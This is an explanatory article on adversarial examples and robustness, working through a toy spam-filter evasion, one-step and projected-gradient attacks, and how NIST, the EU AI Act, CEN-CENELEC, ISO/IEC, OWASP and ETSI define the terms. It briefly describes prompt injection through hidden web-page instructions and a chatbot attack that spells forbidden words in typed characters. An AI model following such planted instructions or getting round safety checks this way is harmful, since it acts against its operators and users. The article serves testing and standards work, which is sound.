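# Adversarial examples and adversarial robustness in AI security frameworks: definitions and their effect on testing

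## How an altered input can make a model fail

An adversarial example is, roughly, an input that someone has made or altered so that an AI system fails on it. In the textbook case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that labels the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly on such inputs. Both terms come from machine-learning research and now also appear in security frameworks, meaning the standards, checklists, taxonomies and laws that set out how to describe, test or assure the security of AI. The frameworks word the definitions differently, so testers who follow different frameworks may attack different inputs and count different things as failures, even on the same model.

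### Classifiers and decision boundaries

The mechanism is easiest to see in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail. A classifier works on features, which are numbers that represent an input, such as the brightness of each pixel or how often each word occurs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model correctly labels most of a large set of labelled examples. The trained model then labels new inputs.

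Many classifiers classify an input in two steps. They compute a continuous score from its features, then compare the score with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first appeared in 2013) describes these steps for a detector of malicious files, where a score below zero means "legitimate" and any other score means "malicious". The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. With two features, the boundary is a line that could be drawn on paper, and with thousands of features it is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions.

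A model's label doesn't show how close an input lies to the decision boundary. If a filter marks every email that scores above zero as spam, emails scoring 0.01 and 50 get the same label, but a trivial edit might get the first one past the filter. An attack succeeds when it moves an input across the boundary without changing what the input is. The altered email still advertises pills, and a person still reads an altered image of a seven as a seven.

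### A worked example

A toy spam filter with made-up weights uses four features, each of which measures, from 0 to 1, how prominent one word is in an email. The filter multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and subtracts 0.9. If the total is positive, it labels the email as spam.

| Word | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
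| meeting | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| free | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| agenda | −2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The original email scores 1.2 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.5, and the filter correctly flags it as spam. If the spammer can change each feature by at most 0.1, the best strategy is to lower the features with positive weights and raise those with negative weights. The altered email scores 1.0 − 0.6 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.9 = −0.3 and passes the filter.

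No single edit would have flipped the answer, because the largest lowers the score by only 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. The direction of the edits also matters. Of the sixteen ways to move four features up or down by 0.1 each, only two flip the answer, so a spammer who edited at random would usually fail.

The change to the input is called the perturbation, and the limit on its size, often written ε, is the perturbation budget. In a linear model like this one, the best attack moves every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that this effect grows with the number of features. If a model has n features and its weights have average absolute value m, the attack shifts the score by ε ×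 m × n, even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

If the toy filter had 10,000 features instead of four, with the same average weight of 2 and the same score of 0.5, changing each feature by just over 0.000025 would be enough to flip its decision. One step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, over 150 times larger. This example somewhat exaggerates the effect, because a real model with 10,000 features would probably produce larger scores too. The comparison with random changes doesn't depend on the score. Random increases and decreases mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of features. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that, for linear classifiers, the gap between random noise and crafted changes is proportional to that square root. With 10,000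 features, a crafted change moves the score roughly a hundred times as far as random changes of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the attack on real data, using a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's clean accuracy (the share of unattacked test inputs it classifies correctly) was therefore 98.4%, and its robust accuracy (the share of all test inputs it still classifies correctly under attack) was 1%. A shift of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. Against GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, a change of 0.007 was enough to alter the label of their example image.

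Deep networks are not linear, so it is less obvious why they share the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, and cited the success of their fast attack as evidence. Fawzi and colleagues attributed the weakness to classifiers that are too inflexible for the task. For a tester, one of Fawzi and colleagues' examples matters more than the dispute. In it, small images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and every vertical-line image is also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can score perfectly by adding up the brightness and ignoring the line. Slightly darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image then flips the label, although the line is still plainly vertical. A classifier can therefore have perfect accuracy on unaltered images and almost no robustness, so a robustness test has to measure something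 that an ordinary accuracy test leaves out.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on altered inputs began roughly with spam. By 2004 spammers had learned to pad their messages with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer. They calculated which edits would get a message past the filter with the least effort, and assumed the spammer would give up if the edits took more effort than delivery was worth. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, then dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly.

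In 2013 two groups independently found a more general method, using an optimisation algorithm to search for the change. They searched for slightly different things. Biggio and colleagues, who studied detectors of malicious PDF files, set a maximum distance from the original file and looked for the version within that limit that the detector would most confidently pass as harmless. They reasoned that a defender could catch a file that only just crossed the boundary by slightly adjusting the detector's threshold. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images.

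For every network they studied and every sample they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an altered version that the network misclassified. Random noise was much less effective. Even when it was strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable, about half of them were still correctly classified, while crafted changes about a sixteenth as large left none correctly classified. Networks trained on entirely different data also misclassified many of the crafted images.

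Biggio and Roli (2017) complained in *Wild Patterns* that researchers kept dating the field from the deep-learning results and rediscovering findings already in the spam literature. They had a point, but the filters of 2004 and the networks of 2013 are both generations behind the systems that frameworks now cover, so their error rates are not reliable estimates for a current model. The underlying idea of searching for an input on the wrong side of a decision boundary is still in use.

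### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

The attacks described so far are all evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates evasion from two other families of attack.

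Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself so that the decision boundary is in the wrong place. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. A filter that withstands every reworded email can still be vulnerable to poisoning, so high robust accuracy is no evidence of whether a model can be poisoned.

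In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to steal information, such as whether a certain patient's record was in the training data, or enough about the model to build a copy. The model may answer every query correctly throughout the attack.

These distinctions are clear in principle, but attacks on privacy and attacks that use up a system's computing power also work by sending inputs. *Input threats*, part of a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), groups evasion, data extraction, model theft and resource exhaustion under one heading because they all arrive through the input. It also lists prompt injection, which places instructions in a model's input to make the model act against its intended use. "Attack through the input" is therefore a wider category than "adversarial example" in the 2013 sense, and how much wider depends on the framework.

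### Malicious inputs, noise and changed conditions

Inputs can also be corrupted without an attacker, as when a camera shakes, a lens frosts over or a microphone picks up wind. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a test with fifteen types of corruption, such as blur, fog and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity. The score is an average over these corruptions. They describe adversarial robustness, by contrast, as a measure of the worst case over small changes tailored to the classifier.

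A defence can improve a model's average performance on disturbed inputs without protecting it against the worst case, a deliberate attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence which attackers had already bypassed still made a network substantially steadier under everyday disturbances. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly disturbed digits, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, only slightly better than the 89.4% for a network without such training. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%. A vendor's good results on noisy images are therefore useful, but they don't establish adversarial robustness.

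Changed conditions are a slower problem. A spam filter trained last year becomes less accurate as products and slang change. Dalvi and colleagues explained that methods for coping with this kind of drift don't solve the adversarial problem, because they allow the data to change over time but don't allow the change to depend on the classifier. Slang would have changed whatever filter was running, whereas a spammer edits messages in response to the particular filter in use.

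The input alone may not show whether a change is an attack or an everyday corruption. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords) for which 100 of the 4,600 uncertain cases analysed were adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. Blur is also one of the fifteen everyday corruptions, so the same blurred image could belong to a noise test or to an attack, depending on who blurred it and why. A definition has to settle whether the person and the motive matter.

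### The vocabulary of a test

A test against malicious inputs needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. A white-box test assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box test assumes little more than the ability to query it. If the system has a defence, the tester also needs an adaptive attack, which is designed against that defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have a history of publishing defences after weak tests, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences.

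The tester also has to specify the maintained property, which is the behaviour the model must keep under attack. For a spam filter this is a correct label, for a chatbot it may be a refusal, and for an AI agent it may be a completed task.

Besides robust accuracy, a report may give an attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. This rate is hard to interpret unless the report also states which inputs and how many attempts it counts. Less often, a report gives certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within the stated budget can alter the output. The test context is everything a reader must know about the test to interpret any of these figures.

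### Taxonomies, checklists, standards and laws

The frameworks that define these terms are different kinds of documents with different uses. NIST's is a taxonomy that names and sorts attacks. Vassilev and colleagues wrote it for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and they intend it to inform other standards. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

OWASP's guide is closer to the work of an engineer or a security team because it pairs threats with countermeasures. For example, its section on limiting how often a user can query a model shows that an attack needing 10,000 queries would take about seven days at one query a minute. OWASP also publishes a checklist, the AI Security Verification Standard, which turns such advice into requirements that an assessor can mark as met or unmet.

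Technical standards come from bodies such as ISO and IEC internationally, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe. They define terms, set requirements and sometimes specify test methods, which buyers can write into contracts and auditors can check against. The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems but leaves much of the technical detail to standards, so a standards committee's definition can determine what a company has to test.

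## How security frameworks word the two definitions

### The documents and their standing

Seven documents contain the definitions most likely to shape a test. The only one that is law is the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2024. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, technical measures against a list of attacks that includes "adversarial examples or model evasion". CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026) is a draft European standard meant to support Article 15(5). It went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.

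ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) is also a draft. This part of the series, DIS 24029-3, covers statistical test methods and is dated 8 December 2025. Both drafts are marked as subject to change without notice, so a contract or test report quoting either one should give its date. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is finished. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

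The other three are voluntary. NIST finalized its taxonomy in March 2025. The glossary of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) has no date, and its Japanese edition, *用語集* ("Glossary"), gives the definitions in English. OWASP's AI Exchange, the online guide that contains *Input threats*, has no edition date either, and its wording has changed over time.

| Document | Status | Adversarial example | Adversarial robustness |
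|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2 | Final, March 2025; voluntary | "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" | No entry |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Law, June 2024 | "inputs designed to cause" the model "to make a mistake" | Not defined |
| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Draft for comment, May 2026 | "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", with "significantly different and unwanted behaviour" | No entry |
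| ISO/IEC, DIS 24029-3 | Draft for comment, December 2025 | "inputs with slight perturbations designed to cause incorrect response"; also "inputs specifically designed to deceive the neural network" | Ability to "maintain correct outputs when faced with adversarial examples" |
| AISVS | Undated; voluntary | "deliberately crafted to cause an AI model to make a mistake" | Ability to "maintain its performance and resist being fooled or manipulated" |
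| OWASP, AI Exchange | Undated web guide; voluntary | "carefully crafted inputs"; also "a minor change of an input that leads to a wanted result" | "the sensitivity to adversarial examples" |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Final, December 2025 | Not defined; an "adversarial attack" is an "attempt to manipulate an AI model" | Not defined |

Some of these quotations have more authority within their documents than others. NIST, CEN-CENELEC and AISVS put their definitions in a glossary or a clause of terms. The ISO/IEC draft's clause of terms adds only one term of its own, "stability". The draft discusses adversarial examples and adversarial robustness only in running text, where a committee is less likely to have argued over each word.

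### The size of the change

CEN-CENELEC's entry is the strictest on size. An input qualifies only if it includes a "small perturbation", and the example given is artificial noise that misleads an image recogniser. The entry gives no number and no way to measure distance, so the tester has to supply both. In the toy spam filter, a budget of 0.1 per feature gets the email through, while a budget of 0.05 lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.1 and the filter still flags it. Both budgets are small in the ordinary sense, so two testers could follow the same definition and reach opposite results.

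NIST's glossary requires a modification but sets no limit on it. The AI Act and AISVS don't require a modification, so an email that a spammer writes from scratch to beat a filter can qualify as an input designed to cause a mistake, although there is no original to compare it with. AISVS puts "often" before "subtle perturbations imperceptible to humans", so subtlety is typical but not required.

Whether a change is "small" also depends on what the tester measures. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on chatbots that replaces a forbidden word with a picture of that word built from typed characters. The change is large when counted in characters, but Vassilev and colleagues put the change in meaning at exactly zero.

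A size condition also needs an input to compare against, and the documents use different ones. CEN-CENELEC uses "a typical or expected input", while the AI Exchange uses an input that the model already handles properly. Suppose a model mislabels an unaltered photograph and still mislabels it after a tester adds noise. Under the AI Exchange's wording, the noisy photograph is not an adversarial example, because the model did not handle the original properly. The photograph still counts as a failure in robust accuracy, but it may be left out of an attack success rate.

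### Intent

The AI Act, AISVS and both ISO/IEC wordings require intent, since they describe the input as "designed" or "deliberately crafted". NIST's glossary entry and CEN-CENELEC's entry describe only an input and its effect. CEN-CENELEC introduces the attacker in a note, which states that adversarial attacks "rely on carefully crafting or selecting" adversarial examples.

The word "selecting" widens the range of attacks covered. An attacker might photograph a road sign from a hundred angles and submit the one picture that the model misreads, without altering a pixel. The note covers this attack, at least if the unusual angle counts as a small perturbation. NIST's "modified" seems to exclude it, and "crafted" probably does too, since the attacker only selected the picture from a set.

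In a laboratory the intent condition hardly matters, since the tester always means to make the model fail. It matters more in deployment, where a company that finds a misread image in its logs has to decide whether to record it as an attack. The company often can't tell from the image alone, as the blurred phishing pages showed. A definition that doesn't require intent is easier to apply to logs, but it also covers inputs that fool the model by accident.

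### Success

In three of the documents, an input must cause a failure to meet the definition. In NIST's glossary the sample "induces" a failure, in CEN-CENELEC's entry the perturbation "results in" one, and in the AI Exchange the model "fails on these malicious inputs". The definitions in the AI Act, AISVS and ISO/IEC require only that somebody designed the input to cause a failure.

The two definitions can give different counts of adversarial examples for the same test. Suppose a tester perturbs 1,000 images and 300 of them fool the model. If the definition requires success, the tester has produced 300 adversarial examples, but if it requires only that the images be designed to fool the model, all 1,000 count. The attack success rate is 30% in both cases. A statement such as "the model withstood 70% of the adversarial examples" makes sense only under the design-based definition, because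 under the success-based one every adversarial example has fooled the model.

Success-based definitions also tie the term to one model. An altered image may be an adversarial example for last year's classifier and an ordinary input for this year's. If a vendor downloads thousands of images that fooled the old classifier and the new one labels them all correctly, AISVS's wording counts them all as adversarial examples that the new classifier resisted, while NIST's wording counts none of them as adversarial examples for that classifier. NIST's reading is less flattering and probably more accurate, because nobody has yet tried to attack the new model.

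### What counts as failure

The AI Act and AISVS use the word "mistake", which fits classifiers well but chatbots less well. A classifier that labels an image of a stop sign "speed limit" has clearly made a mistake. If a chatbot accurately follows an instruction hidden in a web page, its designers will object, but it isn't obvious that the model made a mistake.

NIST's "misbehavior" seems to cover such cases, though the glossary has no entry for the word. CEN-CENELEC requires behaviour that is both "significantly different" and "unwanted". A photo tagger that switches from "husky" to "malamute" has made a mistake, which satisfies the AI Act's wording, but few people would call the change significant.

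The documents also differ on whether the model or the whole AI system has to fail. The AI Act, AISVS and NIST's glossary refer to the model, while CEN-CENELEC's entry refers to the AI system, which includes the components around the model. This difference matters for the commercial phishing detector, which, as Vassilev and colleagues note, passes its uncertain cases, including the adversarial pages, to human analysts. The attackers kept the model from giving the correct answer but did not get it to classify the pages as harmless. If the analysts then identified the pages as phishing, the system may have worked as its owner wanted, and it is debatable whether CEN-CENELEC's entry would apply.

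### How NIST's wording changed

NIST once used a much narrower definition. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, an October 2019 NIST draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, required a "small but intentionally worst-case perturbation" of a clean example that makes the model "output an incorrect answer". NIST replaced it in March 2023 with the first draft of the current taxonomy. The 2025 glossary no longer requires the perturbation to be small or intentional. The example must still succeed in causing an error, but the glossary widens "incorrect answer" to "misclassification or misbehavior".

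A neighbouring entry, on integrity, also became broader between the two latest editions. NIST (2024), in the edition labelled 2023, described an integrity attack as one that changes a model's "output prediction". The 2025 entry for an integrity violation covers any AI system "forced to misperform against its intended objectives". Classifiers produce predictions, but a chatbot or an agent can misperform in many other ways, so the newer wording suits the generative systems that take up a large part of the 2025 taxonomy.

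NIST's 2019 draft defined robustness as the ability to "maintain correct and reliable performance under different conditions", and gave unseen, noisy and adversarially manipulated data as examples. The 2025 glossary has no entry for robustness of any kind. Vassilev and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" in a heading, and in their summary they apply "robustness" to systems that withstand attacks in general, including attacks on privacy. A vendor that promises adversarial robustness "as defined in NIST AI 100-2" therefore commits to nothing specific.

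### Adversarial robustness in the other documents

AISVS defines adversarial robustness as the ability to maintain "performance", which is usually an average over many inputs. The ISO/IEC draft instead refers to maintaining "correct outputs". It also distinguishes adversarial robustness from stability, which means that the output stays the same whether or not it was right.

The two documents also differ in which attacks they cover. AISVS's definition applies to "intentionally crafted, malicious inputs", which could include prompt injection. ISO/IEC's applies to adversarial examples with "slight perturbations", so it covers only small changes to an input. The ISO/IEC draft also places adversarial robustness under "in-domain robustness", meaning behaviour on inputs within the system's intended use. Its example of an out-of-domain input is Austrian German spoken to a recogniser built for the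 German of Germany. An attacker could still use such an input, but an attack that defeated the recogniser with an unfamiliar accent would fall outside adversarial robustness as the draft classifies it.

The OWASP AI Exchange defines adversarial robustness as "the sensitivity to adversarial examples", which reverses the meaning, because a model that is very sensitive to adversarial examples has little robustness. This is clearly unintended, since the same passage describes a robust model as one whose output doesn't change significantly for minor changes in input. But if someone copied the definition into a contract with a minimum score, the contract could be read as requiring a minimum level of sensitivity.

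The AI Act does not define the two terms, but it treats robustness and adversarial examples separately. Article 15(4) covers robustness against errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) includes adversarial examples under cybersecurity. In the Act's terms, a test against adversarial examples is therefore primarily evidence of cybersecurity.

### Documents with more than one wording

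The ISO/IEC draft's list of measurable properties describes adversarial robustness in terms of "slight perturbations". Its description of adversarial testing is broader, counting any input "specifically designed to deceive the neural network" as an adversarial example and mentioning slight perturbations only as one example. A tester could therefore include a heavily stickered road sign in the adversarial test under the broader wording and report the result as adversarial robustness, which the draft describes more narrowly. The draft's short passage on measurement assumes a fixed maximum perturbation, so it fits only the narrower wording.

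The AI Exchange also defines adversarial examples in two ways. Its entry on evasion describes them as "carefully crafted inputs" and includes visible patches and adversarial clothing, but its entry on evasion-robust models requires "a minor change". An earlier version of the guide, OWASP's *Threats through use*, distinguished evasion from adversarial examples more clearly. It defined evasion as any input intentionally designed to make a model behave in an unwanted way, and gave "adversarial examples" as a common name for the inputs in one category of evasion, which used small perturbations.

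In prEN 18282, the scope clause repeats the AI Act almost word for word, referring to inputs designed to cause a mistake, but the definition entry adds a size condition that the Act lacks. Even NIST's taxonomy isn't uniform. Its chapter on evasion describes adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to any class they choose, "often with only minimal perturbation". The glossary requires only a misclassification, and the evasion chapter itself also describes untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label.

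### Six inputs under each wording

The differences are easier to see on particular inputs. The table below sorts six of them:

- an image with computed noise too faint to notice, which fools the model
- an image with the same kind of noise, which the model still labels correctly
- a road sign on which someone has put visible stickers to mislead the model
- a photograph taken in fog, with no attacker involved
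- a phishing page that its maker has cropped to get past a detector
- a web page with hidden instructions for an AI assistant

Every input except the failed noise is assumed to lead to a wrong or unwanted result. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the tester interprets "small", "slight" or "minor". "Own entry" means the document treats the input as prompt injection.

| Wording | Noise that works | Noise that fails | Stickers | Fog | Cropped page | Hidden instructions |
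|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, glossary | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Own entry |
| AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Arguable |
| CEN-CENELEC, entry | Yes | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Own entry |
| ISO/IEC, "slight perturbations" | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | Depends | Arguable |
| ISO/IEC, "designed to deceive" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Arguable |
| AISVS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Own entry |
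| OWASP, "crafted inputs" | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Own entry |
| OWASP, "minor change" | Yes | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Own entry |

Computed noise that fools the model is the only input that counts as an adversarial example under every definition. A vendor that runs only a noise test can therefore truthfully say that it has tested against adversarial examples as any of these documents defines them. That test fully covers the narrow definitions but only a small part of the broad ones.

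Noise that fails to fool the model belongs in the test log under any definition, because testers need it to calculate a success rate. The definitions from NIST, CEN-CENELEC and the AI Exchange give testers no reason to keep it.

NIST clearly treats stickers on road signs as evasion, since Vassilev and colleagues list them among evasion attacks. Stickers also clearly fit the AI Exchange's entry on evasion. Under CEN-CENELEC's wording, whether they count depends on how the tester measures the change. A sticker that covers 5% of a sign is a small change if the tester counts altered pixels. If the tester measures how much each pixel's value changes, a black sticker on a white background is the largest change possible.

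**Fog** is the oddest case. Light fog that confuses a model could qualify as an adversarial example under CEN-CENELEC's entry and the AI Exchange's "minor change" wording, because neither mentions an attacker. CEN-CENELEC's phrase "typical or expected input" could exclude it, since fog is an expected input for a car that has to drive in it. NIST's glossary excludes a photograph taken in real fog because the photograph is unmodified, but it would cover one to which a tester added fog with software. NIST's taxonomy as a whole would still exclude the edited photograph, because Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that arise outside adversarial use. ISO/IEC's draft includes weather among the disturbances to test, separately from adversarial testing, which seems the most sensible place for it.

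A size condition causes the most problems with cropped pages. Cropping can remove half of an image, which is hard to call small, yet attackers have used it against a commercial detector. CEN-CENELEC's draft addresses this in its separate entry for "model evasion", an attack in which the attacker "is able to alter correct behaviour" on specific inputs. That entry has no size condition and would cover both the crop and the stickers, but a tester might quote only the adversarial-example entry.

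**Hidden instructions** have their own entry in four of the documents. OWASP's AI Exchange most clearly separates prompt injection, which misleads a model with instructions, from evasion, which misleads it with data. The distinction is less clear in NIST's glossary, where a web page to which an attacker has added a hidden command could count as a "modified testing sample" that induces "misbehavior". ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack covers hidden instructions most plainly, because it includes "unintended outcomes" as well as errors. It is also much broader than the other definitions, since ETSI counts data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack.

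These choices change the attack success rate that a tester can correctly report for the same model. In a hypothetical test of a road-sign reader, 10 of 100 attacks with computed noise succeed, as do 60 of 100 attacks with stickers. A tester who decides that stickers aren't "small" would leave them out and report 10%, while one who follows the AI Act's wording would count all 200 attacks and report 35%.

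### Broad and narrow definitions

The best argument for a narrow definition is that it makes scoring easy to automate. If a change is too small for a person to notice, the original label is still right, so a program can score thousands of altered images without anyone looking at them. With larger changes, someone has to judge whether each label still applies. For example, if an attacker crops a phishing page until only a login box is left, people may disagree about whether it is still recognisable as phishing.

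A limit on the size of the change also makes the search finite, at least in principle. A tester can look for the worst change within the limit, and two laboratories that use the same limit can compare results. Certified robustness needs a limit too, because nobody can search, let alone certify, the set of all inputs that somebody might design to cause a mistake.

The argument for a broad definition is that attackers don't keep to the perturbation budget. Besides the phishing pages, Vassilev and colleagues cite the identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to verify fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud. None of these attacks was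 a small perturbation of an ordinary image, so a vendor that tested only with faint noise would have learned almost nothing about them.

Two cases can't show how common each type of attack is. Known incidents probably understate the use of computed noise, because well-made noise is harder to spot in an archive of photographs than a mask is. But these incidents do show that crude attacks are common enough to test for.

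A narrow definition can also mislead the people who build defences. OWASP warns in the AI Exchange that filters for unusual inputs are often ineffective against evasion, because adversarial samples are "specifically designed to appear similar to normal input by definition". This is a fair point about faint noise, but a team that took it literally might give up on a filter that would have caught masks and badly cropped pages. OWASP itself notes that patches may still be detectable.

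The broad definition is also hard to limit. When a fraudster holds up a photograph of the victim, the face-matching model may correctly report that the face is the victim's. The fault is then in the check that a live person is present, if there is one. Calling the photograph an adversarial example wrongly attributes the failure to the face-matching model, and a defence aimed at that model wouldn't help.

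In Europe the choice of definition may have legal weight. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. If the Commission published a reference to prEN 18282 with its present wording, a provider might argue that it only has to test for the small perturbations described in the entry. The argument would be weak, because the draft's scope clause repeats the Act's broader phrase and its section on countermeasures is headed "Adversarial attacks or model evasion". It would still be safer to remove the size condition from the entry, or to add a note that larger changes fall under model evasion.

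On balance, the broad definition is better for choosing which attacks to test, and the narrow one is better as the basis for any single score. Pooling the results is a mistake because the pooled figure depends on the mix of attacks. The road-sign reader's 35% came from equal numbers of noise and sticker attacks. With 900 noise attacks and 100 sticker attacks at the same success rates, the pooled figure would be 15% for the same model. Separate figures of 10% for noise and 60% for stickers stay the same whatever the mix, and a buyer can see from them that the stickers are the problem.

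## Digital inputs: which changes count

Testing a model against "small" perturbations requires a rule that a program can apply to an original input and an altered one. For images, the rule usually sets a limit, called the perturbation budget, on the distance between the two inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, writes this rule as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, D is the distance between them and ε is the budget. If x′ stays within the budget and the model misclassifies it, x′ is an adversarial example.

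### Three ways to measure a change

Most image tests use one of three distances:

- L0 is the number of values that changed.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance. The tester squares each change, adds up the squares and takes the square root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

For example, the original image could be a row of four greyscale pixels in a striped pattern of 0, 255, 0, 255, where 0 is black and 255 is white.

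| Change | New values | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 8 | 8, 247, 8, 247 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| One pixel moves by 12 | 12, 255, 0, 255 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| One pixel moves by 120 | 120, 255, 0, 255 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| The stripes shift by one pixel | 255, 0, 255, 0 | 4 | 510 | 255 |

Moving one pixel by 12 is a smaller change than moving every pixel by 8 under L0 or L2, but a larger one under L∞. A tester with an L∞ budget of 8 would allow only the change in the first row, while a tester with an L0 budget of one pixel would allow only those in the second and third. Both could say they had tested small changes, although they would have tested none of the same altered images.

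The change in the last row is the largest possible by all three distances, yet a person looking at a fine striped pattern might not notice it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting an ordinary picture sideways by one pixel is also subtle to a person but usually large by any of these measures. Two images equally far from an original by L2 can also look very different from each other. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents attacks for all three distances but acknowledges that none perfectly matches human perception.

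### The 8/255 budget

A common limit on changes to small colour photographs is an L∞ distance of 8/255. One step of brightness is 1/255, so the attacker can make each red, green and blue value up to eight steps lighter or darker, about 3% of the full range.

The figure is a convention, and it suits some images better than others. For handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white, researchers have used a budget of 0.3, almost ten times as large. The leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) ranks models separately for each image dataset and lists L∞ attacks and everyday corruptions in different tables.

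The effect of an L2 budget also depends on image size. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.7 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and about 12.2 for a 224 by 224 one. An L2 budget of 2 would therefore allow this change in the small image but not in the large one.

### Searching within the budget

With a budget of 8/255, each value in an image can take up to 17 levels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. The number of possible altered images is therefore about 3,780 digits long, so nobody can try them all.

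Testers instead treat the search as an optimisation problem. They look for the change δ, no larger than ε, that maximises the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. In a white-box test, the tester can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

The one-step method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced as the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This works perfectly on a linear model such as the toy spam filter, but in a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single large step can overshoot.

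Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8, and the network mislabels the image only when that pixel is between 103 and 105. A one-step attack jumps to 108 and misses the failure. An attack that moves two levels at a time reaches 102, then 104, and finds it. Projected gradient descent, a widely used repeated method, works this way. It takes a small step, then recomputes the gradient before the next one. Vassilev and colleagues describe how it brings the input back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. Ten steps need ten gradient computations instead of one, so a tester with little time may prefer a one-step test.

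Even a long search can miss a failure. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, which roughly means that no known method is fast enough for every large case. They also count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Two tests with the same limit on input changes can therefore give very different results if one uses a stronger search.

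### Text, sound and software

The image rule works because pixels, unlike words, can change by small amounts. If a feature is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, every edit has an L∞ distance of 1. A budget below 1 allows no edits, while a budget of 1 allows the attacker to replace the whole text. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for yes-or-no features like these. Here, L0 is the number of words added or removed.

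The number of edited words doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "the scan was not clear" is a one-word edit that reverses the sentence, while a careful paraphrase might change six words and keep the meaning. Testers therefore need a way to check meaning as well as a limit on edits. The problem is worse for prompts to language models because an attacker may write the whole text.

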